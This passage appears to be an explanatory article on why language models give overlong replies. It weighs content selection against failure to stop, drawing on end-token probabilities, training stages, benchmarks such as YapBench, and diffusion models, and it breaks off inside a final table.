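# Planning versus stopping in language-model responses: where excess text comes from

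## How a language model's reply gets its length

Language models often write more than a request needs. This excess text is measured against a stated sufficient answer, which is the least content that meets the request for a given reader and purpose. The two explanations are that the model selects too much content (a problem of content selection, also called content budgeting or planning) and that it gives a sufficient answer but keeps generating text (a problem of stopping). Both can be true of the same reply. Most of the direct evidence comes from small open models and from one 2026 study.

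In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked several chat models "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, replied only "Jupiter", which is a sufficient answer. DeepSeek-v3.2 named Jupiter in its first sentence, then added a bulleted list covering the planet's diameter, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, and closed with a sentence calling Jupiter the undisputed king of the planets.

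Nearly all of the excess in that reply comes after the answer, but this doesn't show what caused it. The model may have planned to give "the answer plus some key facts" before it produced the first word. Or it may have planned only the answer, and at the end of the first sentence, continuing was more probable than stopping.

### Tokens and the end token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. *Key Concepts*, from the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives a rule of thumb of three to four characters per token in English and 1.5 to 1.8 in Chinese. The model generates a reply one token at a time. At each step, it takes in all the text so far, including the user's message and its own partial reply, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 151,000 for Qwen). The software picks one token, appends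 it to the text and runs the model again, and nothing in this process sets the reply's length in advance.

At every step, one of the candidates is the end token, which ends the reply when the model produces it. Qwen models have two, one that closes a document and one that closes a turn in a conversation. Unless the service imposes its own limit, the step at which the model produces an end token determines the reply's length. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), an audit of services that inflate their output, relies on this fact. The inflation attacks in the audit sharply lowered the average stop probability, which is the probability the model gives to the end token after a particular stretch of text.

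Small changes in the probability of the end token can greatly change the length of a reply. If a model gave the end token a 5% chance at every step, its replies would average 20 tokens, and at 2.5% they would average 40. In real models, this probability varies with the text so far. The end token comes late in every overlong reply, whatever the cause, so its lateness alone can't show whether the excess came from planning or stopping. For example, a model halfway through a list of planetary facts may give the end token a low probability just because the list is unfinished. In that case, the cause of the extra length lies earlier, where the model began the list.

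### Where a model learns to stop

A model first trains only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook The RLHF Book, gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

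Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to answer prompts. The model trains on example conversations with the same next-token objective, except that only the tokens of the replies count towards its error. The examples end with an end token, so the model learns both what replies contain and where they stop. In a small exercise in the textbook, a base model with about a billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and produces its end token.

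A model fine-tuned on long replies will tend to write long replies. According to Qwen, the length a model can generate depends on the length of the turns in its training data. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning is especially sensitive to the surface style of the training text. On the OpenR1-15K training set, standard fine-tuning produced the longest replies of the methods compared and substantially lower accuracy.

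The next stage is preference training. People, or another model standing in for them, compare replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Fine-tuning works token by token, while preference training, as the RLHF Book explains, works on whole replies. A reward for a whole reply doesn't separate its content from its stopping point. If raters favour the longer of two answers, the model can learn either to cover more material or to keep writing after it has answered the question.

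Raters seem to favour longer answers on average. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the growth in length to this preference and compares two replies to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from the Tülu 3 family of open models. The version with only supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs. The version that also had preference training covered similar ground in two paragraphs, five numbered points, four applications, four challenges and a closing paragraph, even though its developers had used a variant of DPO that controls for length.

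It is less clear how strongly the raw preference data favors longer replies. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a 2024 result by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen replies in a preference data set were barely longer than the rejected ones, at 956 characters against 940. These findings can both be right, because according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model correlates only weakly with length on its training pairs but substantially on the replies the model later generates. Developers try to counter the problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model family, reports trying several length cutoffs for the preference data and considering length when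 choosing which version of the model to keep.

### A direct test

A user who gets long replies can ask for short ones, but *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) reports that instructions to be concise control length inconsistently from one model to the next. In *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, Han (2026) asks whether, when such instructions fail, the model includes too much or doesn't stop.

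The main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is near the bottom of a range that runs, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Han fine-tuned three variants of it with the same procedure and the same user messages. What differed was the policy that the assistant was to follow, and the example replies that went with it:

- baseline answers the question directly and in proportion, with no push either way;
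- anti_underanswer avoids giving too little, and adds context, completion or adjacent help where a short answer might fall short;
- minimal_boundary gives the minimum sufficient answer and respects any limit the user sets.

The training data consist of triplets, each with one user message and three replies, one per variant. Han made 240 triplets by expanding each of 12 source cases in Chinese with 5 wrappers and 4 body variants.

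The study measures suppressibility, which is whether a trained-in habit is still visible after the user explicitly asks for a narrower answer. Han argues that default length, meaning how long each variant's replies are without any particular request, is the wrong quantity to measure, because the user loses very little if a model runs long by default but shortens at once when asked. If the variants differed only in default length, the request should remove the difference. A gap that remains after the request suggests a habit that the user can't easily switch off.

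Three prompts make the request on 50 test items that were not used in training. The first, avoid_underanswer, asks for an informative answer without rambling or unrelated expansion. Despite its similar name, this prompt is not tied to the anti_underanswer variant. The second, scope_minimal_sufficient, asks the model to cover only the current request. The third, do_not_add_unasked_help, asks it not to widen the task. The table below lists mean reply lengths in Chinese characters, with the gap between anti_underanswer and baseline and its 95% confidence interval in the last column.

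| Prompt | baseline | anti_underanswer | minimal_boundary | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid_underanswer | 23.44 | 33.78 | 28.74 | +10.34 (1.78 to 19.84) |
| scope_minimal_sufficient | 22.16 | 40.38 | 27.28 | +18.22 (7.96 to 31.68) |
| do_not_add_unasked_help | 24.10 | 28.64 | 26.96 | +4.54 (−0.48 to 9.78) |

The second row is the clearest evidence, because anti_underanswer wrote 82% more than baseline under a plain instruction to stay within the request. Han considers the first row especially revealing, since its prompt permits a fuller answer but warns against sprawl. One could equally argue that some of the extra text is legitimate because the prompt asks for an informative answer. The interval in the third row includes zero, so that gap may be noise. The replies are also short throughout. By Qwen's rule of thumb, 18 Chinese characters come to 10 or 12 tokens, which is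 a clause or a brief sentence, far shorter than the bulleted list about Jupiter. Although minimal_boundary was trained to give the minimum, it wrote slightly more than baseline under all three prompts.

The argument from suppressibility also has a gap. To know whether the request brings the variants' lengths closer together, we need to know how far apart they are without it, and the neutral lengths come only from side probes on other sets of replies. The results of these probes conflict. In one probe of 24 anti_underanswer replies, the average was 56.33 characters under a neutral prompt and 75.17 under a prompt for a minimally sufficient answer, so the request didn't shorten them on average. In another, on a 7-billion-parameter model, anti_underanswer exceeded baseline by 68 characters under a neutral prompt, compared with about 49 when the prompts asked for less. The habit clearly persists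 when the prompt asks for less, but it is harder to tell whether the request weakens it.

### Checks with a shared system prompt

In the main experiment, the variants differed both in their example replies and in the policy-specific wording of their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The extra length might have come from that wording rather than from what the model had learned about how to reply. Han retrained all three variants under a common system prompt, at two sizes. Across the three test prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies averaged 49.75 characters for baseline and 93.30 for anti_underanswer, a gap of 43.55 (95% interval 37.35 to 49.61). At 7 billion parameters, the averages were 33.05 and 81.67, a gap of 48.62 (44.25 to 52.99). The minimal_boundary variant now had the shortest replies at both sizes, averaging 31.55 and 27.34 characters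 respectively.

Without the cue, the gap grew to about four times its average in the main experiment, which is odd if the cue contributed to it. One guess is that under a common prompt the variants differed only in their example replies, so training had to encode the whole difference in the model's weights.

Han also repeated the comparison in English on SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model from a different family. Under each of the three prompts, anti_underanswer exceeded baseline by 83 to 91 characters. For example, it reached 225.7 characters against 137.7 when the prompt asked the model to stay in scope. The ordering holds across two model families, two languages and two sizes of Qwen.

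### What limits the study

One author did all of this work, on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The main experiment's 240 triplets come from only 12 source cases, so they are less varied than a reader might expect from their number. The confidence intervals measure variation among test items but not between training runs.

The only evidence on larger, commercial models is a side benchmark in which Han told six existing models to leave out caveats, suggested next steps or moralising. On the 12 caveat items, GPT-5.1 left out the caveats 10 times and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model 4 times. This suggests that related habits exist in other models, but Han didn't control how those models were trained, so the benchmark can't show where the habits came from.

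The most serious problem is that the anti_underanswer training replies are usually longer than the baseline ones, and by a wider margin than separates baseline from minimal_boundary. Fine-tuning teaches a model to stop where its examples stop, so anti_underanswer may have learned only a typical reply length. Han concedes this and claims no length-matched causal estimate, but gives two reasons to doubt that length explains the whole effect. The first is that the learned gap between anti_underanswer and baseline is larger and steadier than the gap between baseline and minimal_boundary. This is weak evidence, because the training replies have the same uneven gaps in length, and a model that simply imitated length would reproduce them. The second reason is stronger, because it comes from forced-prefix tests, in which the experimenter supplies a sufficient answer and the model can either stop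 or continue. In these tests, anti_underanswer continued more often than baseline. The proper control would be to rewrite all three sets of replies to equal length, though Han warns that this could lower the quality of the examples and introduce a new confound.

Average lengths also can't show whether excess text comes from a failure of planning or of stopping. To separate the two, Han used forced prefixes, annotated and pruned the replies, and ran further rounds of training, and concluded that both failures occur. The averages also can't show how much of a 40-character reply was excess, because that depends on how short a sufficient answer to the same message could have been.

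## What counts as a sufficient answer

A study that measures how much of a reply is excess has to define what would have been a sufficient answer. To locate the excess, it also has to find the sufficiency boundary, the earliest point at which the reply has given a sufficient answer. Excess text is called pre-boundary excess if it comes before that point and post-boundary excess if it comes after, regardless of what caused it.

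In one worked example from Borisov and colleagues, a verbose reply has excess text both before and after the sufficient answer. The request is to count the lines in a file, and the sufficient answer is the command `wc -l file.txt`. The reply explains what the `wc` tool does, gives the command, then describes what it will print. The boundary falls at the end of the command.

### A minimal answer written in advance

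The most direct way to fix the standard is to write the sufficient answer before looking at any reply. Borisov and colleagues did this for 304 English prompts, which make up their benchmark, YapBench. The prompts fall into three categories:

- 60 are empty or ambiguous, such as "42", a row of emoticons or "it doesn't work", and the minimal answer is a brief acknowledgement or a question such as "What do you need help with?";
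- 126 are factual questions with one short, stable answer;
- 118 ask for a single command or line of code.

The minimal answer must be correct and clear to a typical user, and so short that removing any token would make it incorrect or unclear. The benchmark uses the customary answer when several short ones would work. The researchers rewrote or dropped a prompt when reviewers kept disagreeing about its minimal answer.

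A reply's YapScore is its length in characters minus the length of the minimal answer, or zero if the reply is shorter. Formatting marks don't count. The reply about `wc` has 173 characters and the command has 14, so the reply scores 159. A model's score in each category is its median YapScore, which keeps a few very long replies from dominating, and its YapIndex is the unweighted average of the three medians. The table gives results for five of the 76 models tested.

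| Model | Empty or ambiguous | Factual | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Grok-4-fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1199.5 | 985.5 | 2096 | 1427 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest index and GLM-4.5 the highest. Newer models tended to write slightly more excess, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21, across 57 models). GPT-5 came closest of any model to the minimum on factual questions, yet typically wrote 272 characters too many when the prompt gave it almost nothing to answer. A model's excess therefore depends heavily on the kind of request, which a single verbosity figure does not show.

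The score depends on length alone. If a model named Sydney as the capital of Australia, it would score zero, because "Sydney" is shorter than "Canberra". Borisov and colleagues accept this because they chose questions that nearly any current model can answer. The score also ignores position, so we can't tell how many of the 159 excess characters in the `wc` example came before the command. Even a very simple question can have more than one minimal answer. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, one of their examples uses "0°C" and another uses "0". The difference is too small to affect the results, but it shows that the standard is a choice, as the researchers acknowledge.

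### Sorting the text by what it does

A second approach is to start from the replies and classify each stretch of text by what it contributes. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, inspected 300 replies to factual and procedural questions and derived six categories. Two of the researchers then labelled another 500 replies from ten models. The table shows roughly how much of the text fell into each category.

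| Category | Example | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", when the question is the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | a remark that Paris is a centre of art and culture | 21% |
| Irrelevant information | a remark about American recipes, after naming Columbus as the discoverer of America | 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | the steps of adding 2 and 2, before the answer 4 | 11.5% |
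| Conversational enhancement | "Let me know if you need anything else" | 5.2% |
| Redundant information | a second statement that Holland is only part of the Netherlands | about 2%, by subtraction |

On this count, 58% of the text went beyond the minimal answer. This figure doesn't show how many replies contained excess. It also doesn't measure waste, since Poddar and colleagues accept that context and explanation can be worth having. The text marked as the minimal answer can also be wrong, because the annotators didn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

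The large share of irrelevant text may partly reflect the models and the set-up. Much of it came from Microsoft's Phi-3 models and the newer Llama models. On one set of questions about tweets, where the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672 tokens against a cut-off of about 2,000, so many of its replies probably ran until they reached the cut-off. The prompts used a generic layout with separate headings for the question and the response. If this replaced the conversation format the models learned in fine-tuning, it could have made them less likely to produce the token that ends a reply.

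The categories cover text that a reader could do without, but they only partly determine where that text appears in a reply. Redundant text must come after whatever it repeats, while an explanation can come before the answer, as in the sum above, or after it. The borders between categories are also uncertain. Two annotators marked the same 50 replies, and the spans they marked agreed with an F-measure of 0.764, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about redundancy, especially where it was interwoven with the answer. GPT-4o's labels scored only 0.391 against the human labels.

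### A boundary defined by information

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, define the boundary mathematically. They study reasoning traces, the long stretches of working that some models write before a final answer, and they number the sentences of a trace from 1 to T. Their ideal boundary is

$$\tau^* = \min\{t : I(A; R_{>t} \mid Q, Z_t) = 0\}$$

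Here Q is the question, A is the final answer, R_{>t} is all the text after sentence t, and Z_t is a compressed summary of the text so far. I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The boundary is the earliest sentence after which the remaining text adds no information about the answer for someone who already has the question and the summary. He and colleagues prove that past this point the rest of the trace can't change the probability of any candidate answer, so even a perfect reader's best guess stays the same.

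Several things make this an ideal rather than a procedure. Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for free-form text, because that would require the probabilities of every way the trace could have continued. The result also depends on the summary: if it drops a detail that matters, a later sentence that repeats the detail will seem informative and the boundary will move back. And the condition demands exactly zero, which real text may never reach before it ends. He and colleagues allow for this by letting a trace have no boundary. (After the last sentence the condition holds trivially, because no text is left, so the exception only makes sense for points before the end.)

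If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, the question already determines it, so a reader with unlimited ability to calculate needs none of the working. Taken literally, the formula therefore puts the boundary at the start of the trace, before the model has written the answer down. The definition is useful only if it assumes a reader with limited ability to calculate. In practice, He and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter language model mark the sentences that followed the conclusion, for an experiment on removing those sentences from training data.

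The formula also assumes that the text leads up to a separate final answer, as a reasoning trace does. An explanation, a letter or a set of instructions is itself the answer, so there is no short A for its sentences to be informative about.

### A statistical test during generation

The methods so far judge a finished text, but stopping early requires a decision while the model is still writing. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes a test for this. At each token, the test compares the probability from the full model with the probability from a weakened version, called a skeleton. The skeleton may lack the prompt's worked examples or retrieved documents, for example. The lift is the logarithm of the full model's probability divided by the skeleton's. If the full model gives the next token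 a probability of 0.8 and the skeleton gives it 0.2, the lift is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Negative values count as zero, and a cap limits large ones.

The software combines these values into a running score that starts at 1 and grows when the lift rises above its recent average. Generation stops when the score passes a threshold, which depends on the error rate the user will accept. For a rate of 10%, the threshold starts at about 16. The test is called "anytime-valid" because it is meant to allow a check after every token without raising the overall chance of error.

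With a 10% error rate, the guarantee is that the method should have at most a 10% chance of stopping prematurely, meaning before enough lift has built up relative to the skeleton. The theorem has a problem because this bound applies to any required amount of lift, however large. If the requirement is large enough, every stop is premature, so the method could stop on at most 10% of items. Yet in the experiments only about 2% of items ran out of time without a stop. The measured error rates are therefore better evidence than the proof. They ranged from 6.9% to 9.8% on six benchmarks, although a separate breakdown of errors puts the legal benchmark at 11.4%. The method also needed deliberately cautious estimates to stay within its limit. Without them, the error rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 12.4%.

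To measure those rates, Shihab and colleagues let each reply run to its end and extracted the final answer. They counted the text as sufficient at an earlier point if the sentence was complete and the answer so far matched the final one. A wrong answer can pass this test if the model sticks to it. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles too much, one model said that it causes arthritis, and the method stopped there with high lift. The benchmark's reference answer is that nothing harmful happens. Depending on the benchmark, between 13.2% and 22.7% of all outputs had high lift and a wrong answer. On three benchmarks, waiting for the end of a sentence and adding a simple automatic check cut the average share of such outputs from 18.5% to 10.9%. A wrong answer doesn't meet the request, so a reply that contains nothing better has no sufficiency boundary, however stable the answer is.

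Other measures of sufficiency usually agree with the label, which suggests that it is not entirely arbitrary. Shihab and colleagues compared it on GSM8K with three alternatives, based on similarity of meaning, how predictable the continuation was to the model that produced it, and how much uncertainty about the continuation remained. Each agreed with the label in 85% to 91% of cases. GPT-4o's judgments of whether the text at the stopping point was sufficient matched the label on 87% of the mathematics items and 82% of questions that call for a long answer.

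A more serious objection is that the label uses the model's own final answer as the standard. If that answer includes far too much, the text still counts as insufficient until the last item appears. The label can therefore detect text that continues after the answer has settled, but not excess content within the answer.

### Answers without a single boundary

Most of the examples above have one short answer in one place. With other requests, the response may not be sufficient until its very end, or there may be several defensible points at which to consider it sufficient.

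When Poddar and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B how many metres 29 centimetres is, the model stated the conversion rule, worked through the division, reached 0.29 metres and then repeated the result in a closing sentence. The boundary is the first appearance of 0.29. For a reader who wanted only the number, nearly all the excess comes before the boundary, and cutting the reply short enough to remove it would also have removed the answer. Some of the working may have helped the model get the number right, though. If the question had been how to convert centimetres to metres, the same working would have been the answer. In about 19% of the 500 annotated replies, the minimal answer wasn't at the beginning, usually because a conversational opening came first.

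Lists have a clear boundary only when the request sets their length. If a test prompt asks for five things to combine with peanut butter in a sandwich, the sufficient answer ends with the fifth. Another prompt asks for the steps of decision making, and its reference answer has seven, but a sound account could have four or ten. Against a seven-step baseline, an eighth step would be excess, while under a stability test, a ten-step list would be unfinished until the tenth. The boundary is also unclear in long explanatory answers. For an answer about the Industrial Revolution that moved from economic to technological, social and global effects, Shihab and colleagues had to restart their test three times as the topic shifted. Human raters scored the answer's completeness at 4.2 out of 5 with the restarts and 2.1 without them.

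A sufficient answer can include a warning that nobody asked for. Suppose a user asks for the Git command that discards all local changes to a project. `git reset --hard` does this, but the user may not be able to recover the uncommitted work it destroys. Under the YapBench rules for one-line requests, the minimal answer would be the command alone, and a sentence of warning would count as excess. Poddar and colleagues would classify the warning as additional helpful information. The information-based definition would also put it after the boundary, because it adds no information about which command is right. Yet for a user who doesn't know the risk, the command alone isn't a safe answer, so the boundary comes after the warning. Whoever writes the sufficient answer therefore has to consider the user's purpose. Borisov and colleagues plan to add a control set of tasks in which detail is useful,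 so that the benchmark doesn't reward harmful brevity.

An ambiguous request may have several sufficient answers. If the prompt is just "42", a short question back to the user is enough. Gemini 3 Flash instead described the number's appearances in chemistry, baseball and fiction, all of which is excess. The question "What is the largest desert in the world?" has two reasonable readings. Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica, explained that scientists define deserts by their low precipitation, and ended with the three largest deserts, the last of them the Sahara, which it labelled the largest hot desert. The first sentence is sufficient if the user meant any desert, but a user who meant a hot desert doesn't get an answer until the last line, and for that user the sentence about Antarctica is excess.

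Readers also differ in what they already know. To someone who uses a command line every day, `wc -l file.txt` is a complete answer. A beginner might not realise that the number it prints before the file's name is the line count, and might need a sentence explaining the output. A reply that gives the command and then explains the output is therefore sufficient after the command for the first reader, but only after the explanation for the beginner. Poddar and colleagues list this subjectivity among the limits of their work, and YapBench handles it by assuming a typical user.

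When readers need different amounts of detail, a study can mark two boundaries, one for the reader who needs least and one for the reader who needs most. Text after the later boundary is excess for both readers, and a model that writes it has continued past any reasonable stopping point. Text between the boundaries is excess only for the first reader. A study that marks only the earlier boundary will count some explanation that the second reader needs as continuation.

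## Whether choosing content and choosing to stop are separate decisions

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write from left to right. At every step, the model either adds content or stops, and both options belong to the same probability distribution.

An exact formula expresses this. Suppose that a model answers the question about the largest planet 100 times, that 40 of the replies begin with "Jupiter", and that 10 of those 40 consist of that word alone. After "Jupiter", the model stopped in 10 cases out of 40, so its stop probability there is about 25%. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of course notes, give the general form. For any text y with which a reply might start,

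$$P(\text{end} \mid y) = \frac{P(\text{the reply is exactly } y)}{P(\text{the reply begins with } y)}$$

The denominator is the total probability of every complete reply that starts with y, including y itself.

The probabilities of the complete replies therefore determine every stop probability. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines the probability of ending as the ratio. If further training makes the model add a fact about Jupiter's moons to 5 of the 10 one-word replies, the stop probability after "Jupiter" falls from 25% to 12.5%. We could describe this change as new content or as a new failure to stop, and the formula fits both descriptions.

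The model gives each token a weight and divides it by the total to get that token's probability, so only the relative weights matter. If the end token has a weight of 1 and all the other tokens together have a weight of 3, the stop probability is 25%. Either doubling the weight of the other tokens or halving the weight of the end token lowers it to 1 in 7, or about 14%.

In this formal sense, choosing content and choosing to stop are one decision. But the formula holds for any language model, however the model computes its probabilities, so we can't use it to determine what made a reply long.

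### From stop probability to length

Replies usually end where a sentence ends, so that is the natural place to measure. Let s be the stop probability at each sentence end. The chance that the model writes exactly k further sentences is (1 − s)^k × s, and the average number of further sentences is

$$\frac{1-s}{s}$$

If s is 0.5, half of the replies stop at once, a quarter add one sentence, an eighth add two, and so on, for an average of one further sentence. The average is a quarter of a sentence when s is 0.8 and four sentences when s is 0.2. If the model has just given a sufficient answer, every sentence it adds is post-boundary excess.

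At the extreme, a model can reach a point from which it never stops. In an example from Cotterell and colleagues, a model writes strings of a's and b's, and its probability of stopping is zero once it has written a b. Each step is an ordinary choice among symbols, but two thirds of the time the string never ends.

An average can hide very different behaviour. The table compares three imaginary models, each of which has just given a sufficient answer.

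| Model | Stop probability after the answer | After one extra sentence | After two extra sentences | Average extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stops half the time at every sentence end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B: always adds one sentence | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| C: adds a two-sentence item to half of its replies | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Model A seems to have trouble stopping, while B and C seem to include an extra item and then stop promptly. A researcher couldn't tell the three apart from the average alone, and couldn't tell A from C by measuring the stop probability right after the answer.

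Even the full set of stop probabilities can't show whether a model planned where to stop. A fourth model could fix the number of extra sentences before it starts: none in half of its replies, one in a quarter, two in an eighth, and so on. Its stop probabilities would match model A's exactly, even though it plans the length of every reply. To find the cause, researchers have to intervene on the model or look at its internal states.

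### Position and cause

The position of excess text in a reply is easier to observe than its cause, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a reply has 120 words, but a sufficient answer needs only 20. If the reply completes that answer at word 70, it has 50 words of excess before the sufficiency boundary and 50 after. If the same content is reordered so that the answer comes first, the boundary moves to word 20 and all 100 excess words come after it.

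Han's annotation labels depend on where the excess text appears. A response has a planning failure if it includes too much before a sufficient answer, and a stopping failure if it continues after one. The first version of the 120-word reply therefore has both failures, and the second has only a stopping failure. The label names suggest causes, but reordering the reply changed its labels without changing what the model included.

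An instruction about order could have the same effect on real replies. When Han told the anti_underanswer variant to give its answer first, its replies averaged 76.67 characters, compared with 87.17 when told to give a minimal answer. The baseline variant averaged about 26 under either prompt. Wherever anti_underanswer did put the answer first, its excess text must have come after the boundary, whatever caused it.

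The hardest case is a caveat that the model was going to include from the start but writes last. Suppose that people ask a model 100 times how long to hard-boil an egg. In 35 replies, it begins by warning that eggs take longer at high altitude. In 60, it gives the cooking time and then the warning. The other 5 give only the time. The warning appears in 95% of the replies, on either side of the answer, which suggests that the question itself brings it up. It is late in most of the replies, but including it is a matter of content selection. ("Going to include" means only that the warning was already very likely before the model wrote the answer.)

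Measuring the stop probability wouldn't show whether the model planned the warning or had trouble stopping. Of the 65 replies that give the time first, only 5 end there, so the stop probability after the answer is about 8%. A model that had trouble stopping would have the same low probability. Raising the stop probability would remove the warning in either case, so that wouldn't identify the cause either.

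Excess text before the boundary is less ambiguous. It can't come from a failure to end the reply, because a reply that ended before the boundary wouldn't contain a sufficient answer. However, the model may have needed some of this text to work out the right answer.

Reasoning models complicate this, since they can settle on an answer long before they write it down. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted Qwen3-4B's reasoning at successive points and made the model answer immediately. The predicted answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the answer last changed, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average. If the reasoning counts as part of the reply, this text comes before the boundary, because the model hasn't yet stated its answer. But it resembles a stopping failure, since the model could have ended its reasoning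 sooner and given the same answer.

### Three accounts and what they predict

The two explanations of excess text, alone or together, give three accounts:

- **Content selection.** The model settles on more content than the request needs, writes it, and then stops. The excess can appear anywhere in the reply.
- **Continuation.** The model settles on about the right content and writes it, but the stop probability is then too low, so it goes on. Nothing fixes the extra material in advance, and all of it comes after the boundary.
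- **Both.** The model selects too much content and also tends to go on after writing it.

The first two accounts make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter intervenes.

| Intervention | Content selection predicts | Continuation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for fewer points | Excess shrinks on both sides of the boundary | Most of the excess remains |
| End the reply at the boundary | Earlier excess remains, and a list or argument may break off | All the excess disappears and the reply is complete |
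| Ask for the answer first | Total length stays about the same, with more of it after the answer | Little changes |
| Supply a sufficient answer as a forced prefix | The model stops, unless an item it tends to include is still missing | The model often continues, with material that varies from one attempt to the next |
| Shorten the wording but keep every point | The reply is still too long | The reply is still too long, but deleting its end is enough |

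If both causes operate, each intervention should remove only part of the excess. Stopping at the boundary would leave the excess that came before it, and a model asked for fewer points would still tend to run on.

These predictions are less distinct in practice. A request for fewer points stays in the model's input throughout the reply, so it may raise the stop probability directly as well as reduce the content. A forced prefix doesn't remove content selection either, because the question is still in the input alongside the supplied answer. If the question is about boiling eggs, the altitude warning may still be the most likely next sentence. If the text after the prefix is a warning that also appears early in other replies, that suggests content selection, while a different afterthought on each attempt suggests continuation.

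Code generation illustrates the continuation account well. In a preliminary experiment, *Babbling Suppression* (2026) gave code models up to 1,000 tokens for tasks whose reference solutions typically take 100 to 200. Correct solutions usually appeared at the beginning of the output, and the models tended to keep writing afterward. When the user needs only the function, later processing typically discards the rest. However, a model may have planned from the start to write both a function and a usage example, and the position of the extra text can't rule that out.

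Some evidence also suggests that instructions and stopping rules have different effects. *Say Less, Mean Better* found that a stopping rule without safeguards for the structure of the text did little better than simply cutting replies short. Combining conciseness instructions with a guarded stopping rule produced better replies with about the same number of tokens. We would expect this if excess text comes from both selecting too much content and stopping too late, because the instruction would reduce the content and the rule would end replies that run on. But content selection alone could also explain the result. A reply with fewer points reaches a natural end sooner, so a stopping rule is less likely to interrupt it.

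### Diffusion models as a contrast

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions, called masks, and fills them in over several passes, in any order rather than from left to right. On each pass, it gives every position a probability for every token, including the end token. As *Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, these probabilities provide an estimate of the output's length at every pass, even before the model commits to any token.

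Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui (2026), in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models*, calculate the expected length from one pass over a blank canvas. They treat the end-token probability at position k, written h_k, as the chance that the reply ends there given that it hasn't ended earlier. This is the counterpart of the stop probability in an autoregressive model. For a canvas of T positions, the expected length is

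$$E[L] = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \; \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} (1-h_i)$$

The product is the chance that the reply is still going at position k. An autoregressive model calculates its stop probability after a particular prefix, but a blank canvas has no prefix, so Kobyzev and colleagues have to assume that the end-token probabilities at different positions are independent, given the prompt. They tested the method on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the expected length as the canvas size instead of the usual 1,024 positions. Generation became roughly three to seven times faster on reasoning and coding benchmarks, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

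A similar early estimate appears in DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that starts from random tokens instead of masks. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) prompted it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first pass, much of the wording was still uncertain, but the model already gave padding, the filler that follows the end of a reply, a probability close to 1 at every position beyond the 55th. The final reply had 50 tokens.

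Engels and colleagues take the padding probability at a position as the chance that the reply has ended by that point, while Kobyzev and colleagues take it as the chance that the reply ends exactly there. The choice can greatly change the expected length. If the probability were 0.5 at each of 10 positions, Kobyzev's method would give about 2 tokens and Engels's would give 5.

DiffusionGemma's early estimate shows that a model can settle roughly how much it will write before it settles the wording, but it doesn't show that length is independent of content. The prompt specified two sentences, and Engels and colleagues varied that number when they checked the estimates against the final lengths. A model with only a rough outline could also estimate how much space it would take. Autoregressive models don't display their future text like this, although their internal states may carry information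 about it.

The size of the canvas also affects how much a diffusion model writes. In *ρ-EOS*, Yang, Jiang and Shao (2026) ran the masked diffusion model LLaDA-Instruct-8B with canvases of different sizes. The table gives the average number of tokens it wrote, excluding padding, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH500).

| Canvas (tokens) | GSM8K: tokens written | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH500: tokens written | MATH500: accuracy |
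|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 62.1 | 47.9% | 61.7 | 24.0% |
| 256 | 233.7 | 77.8% | 244.7 | 35.4% |
| 512 | 286.8 | 83.6% | 423.9 | 38.4% |
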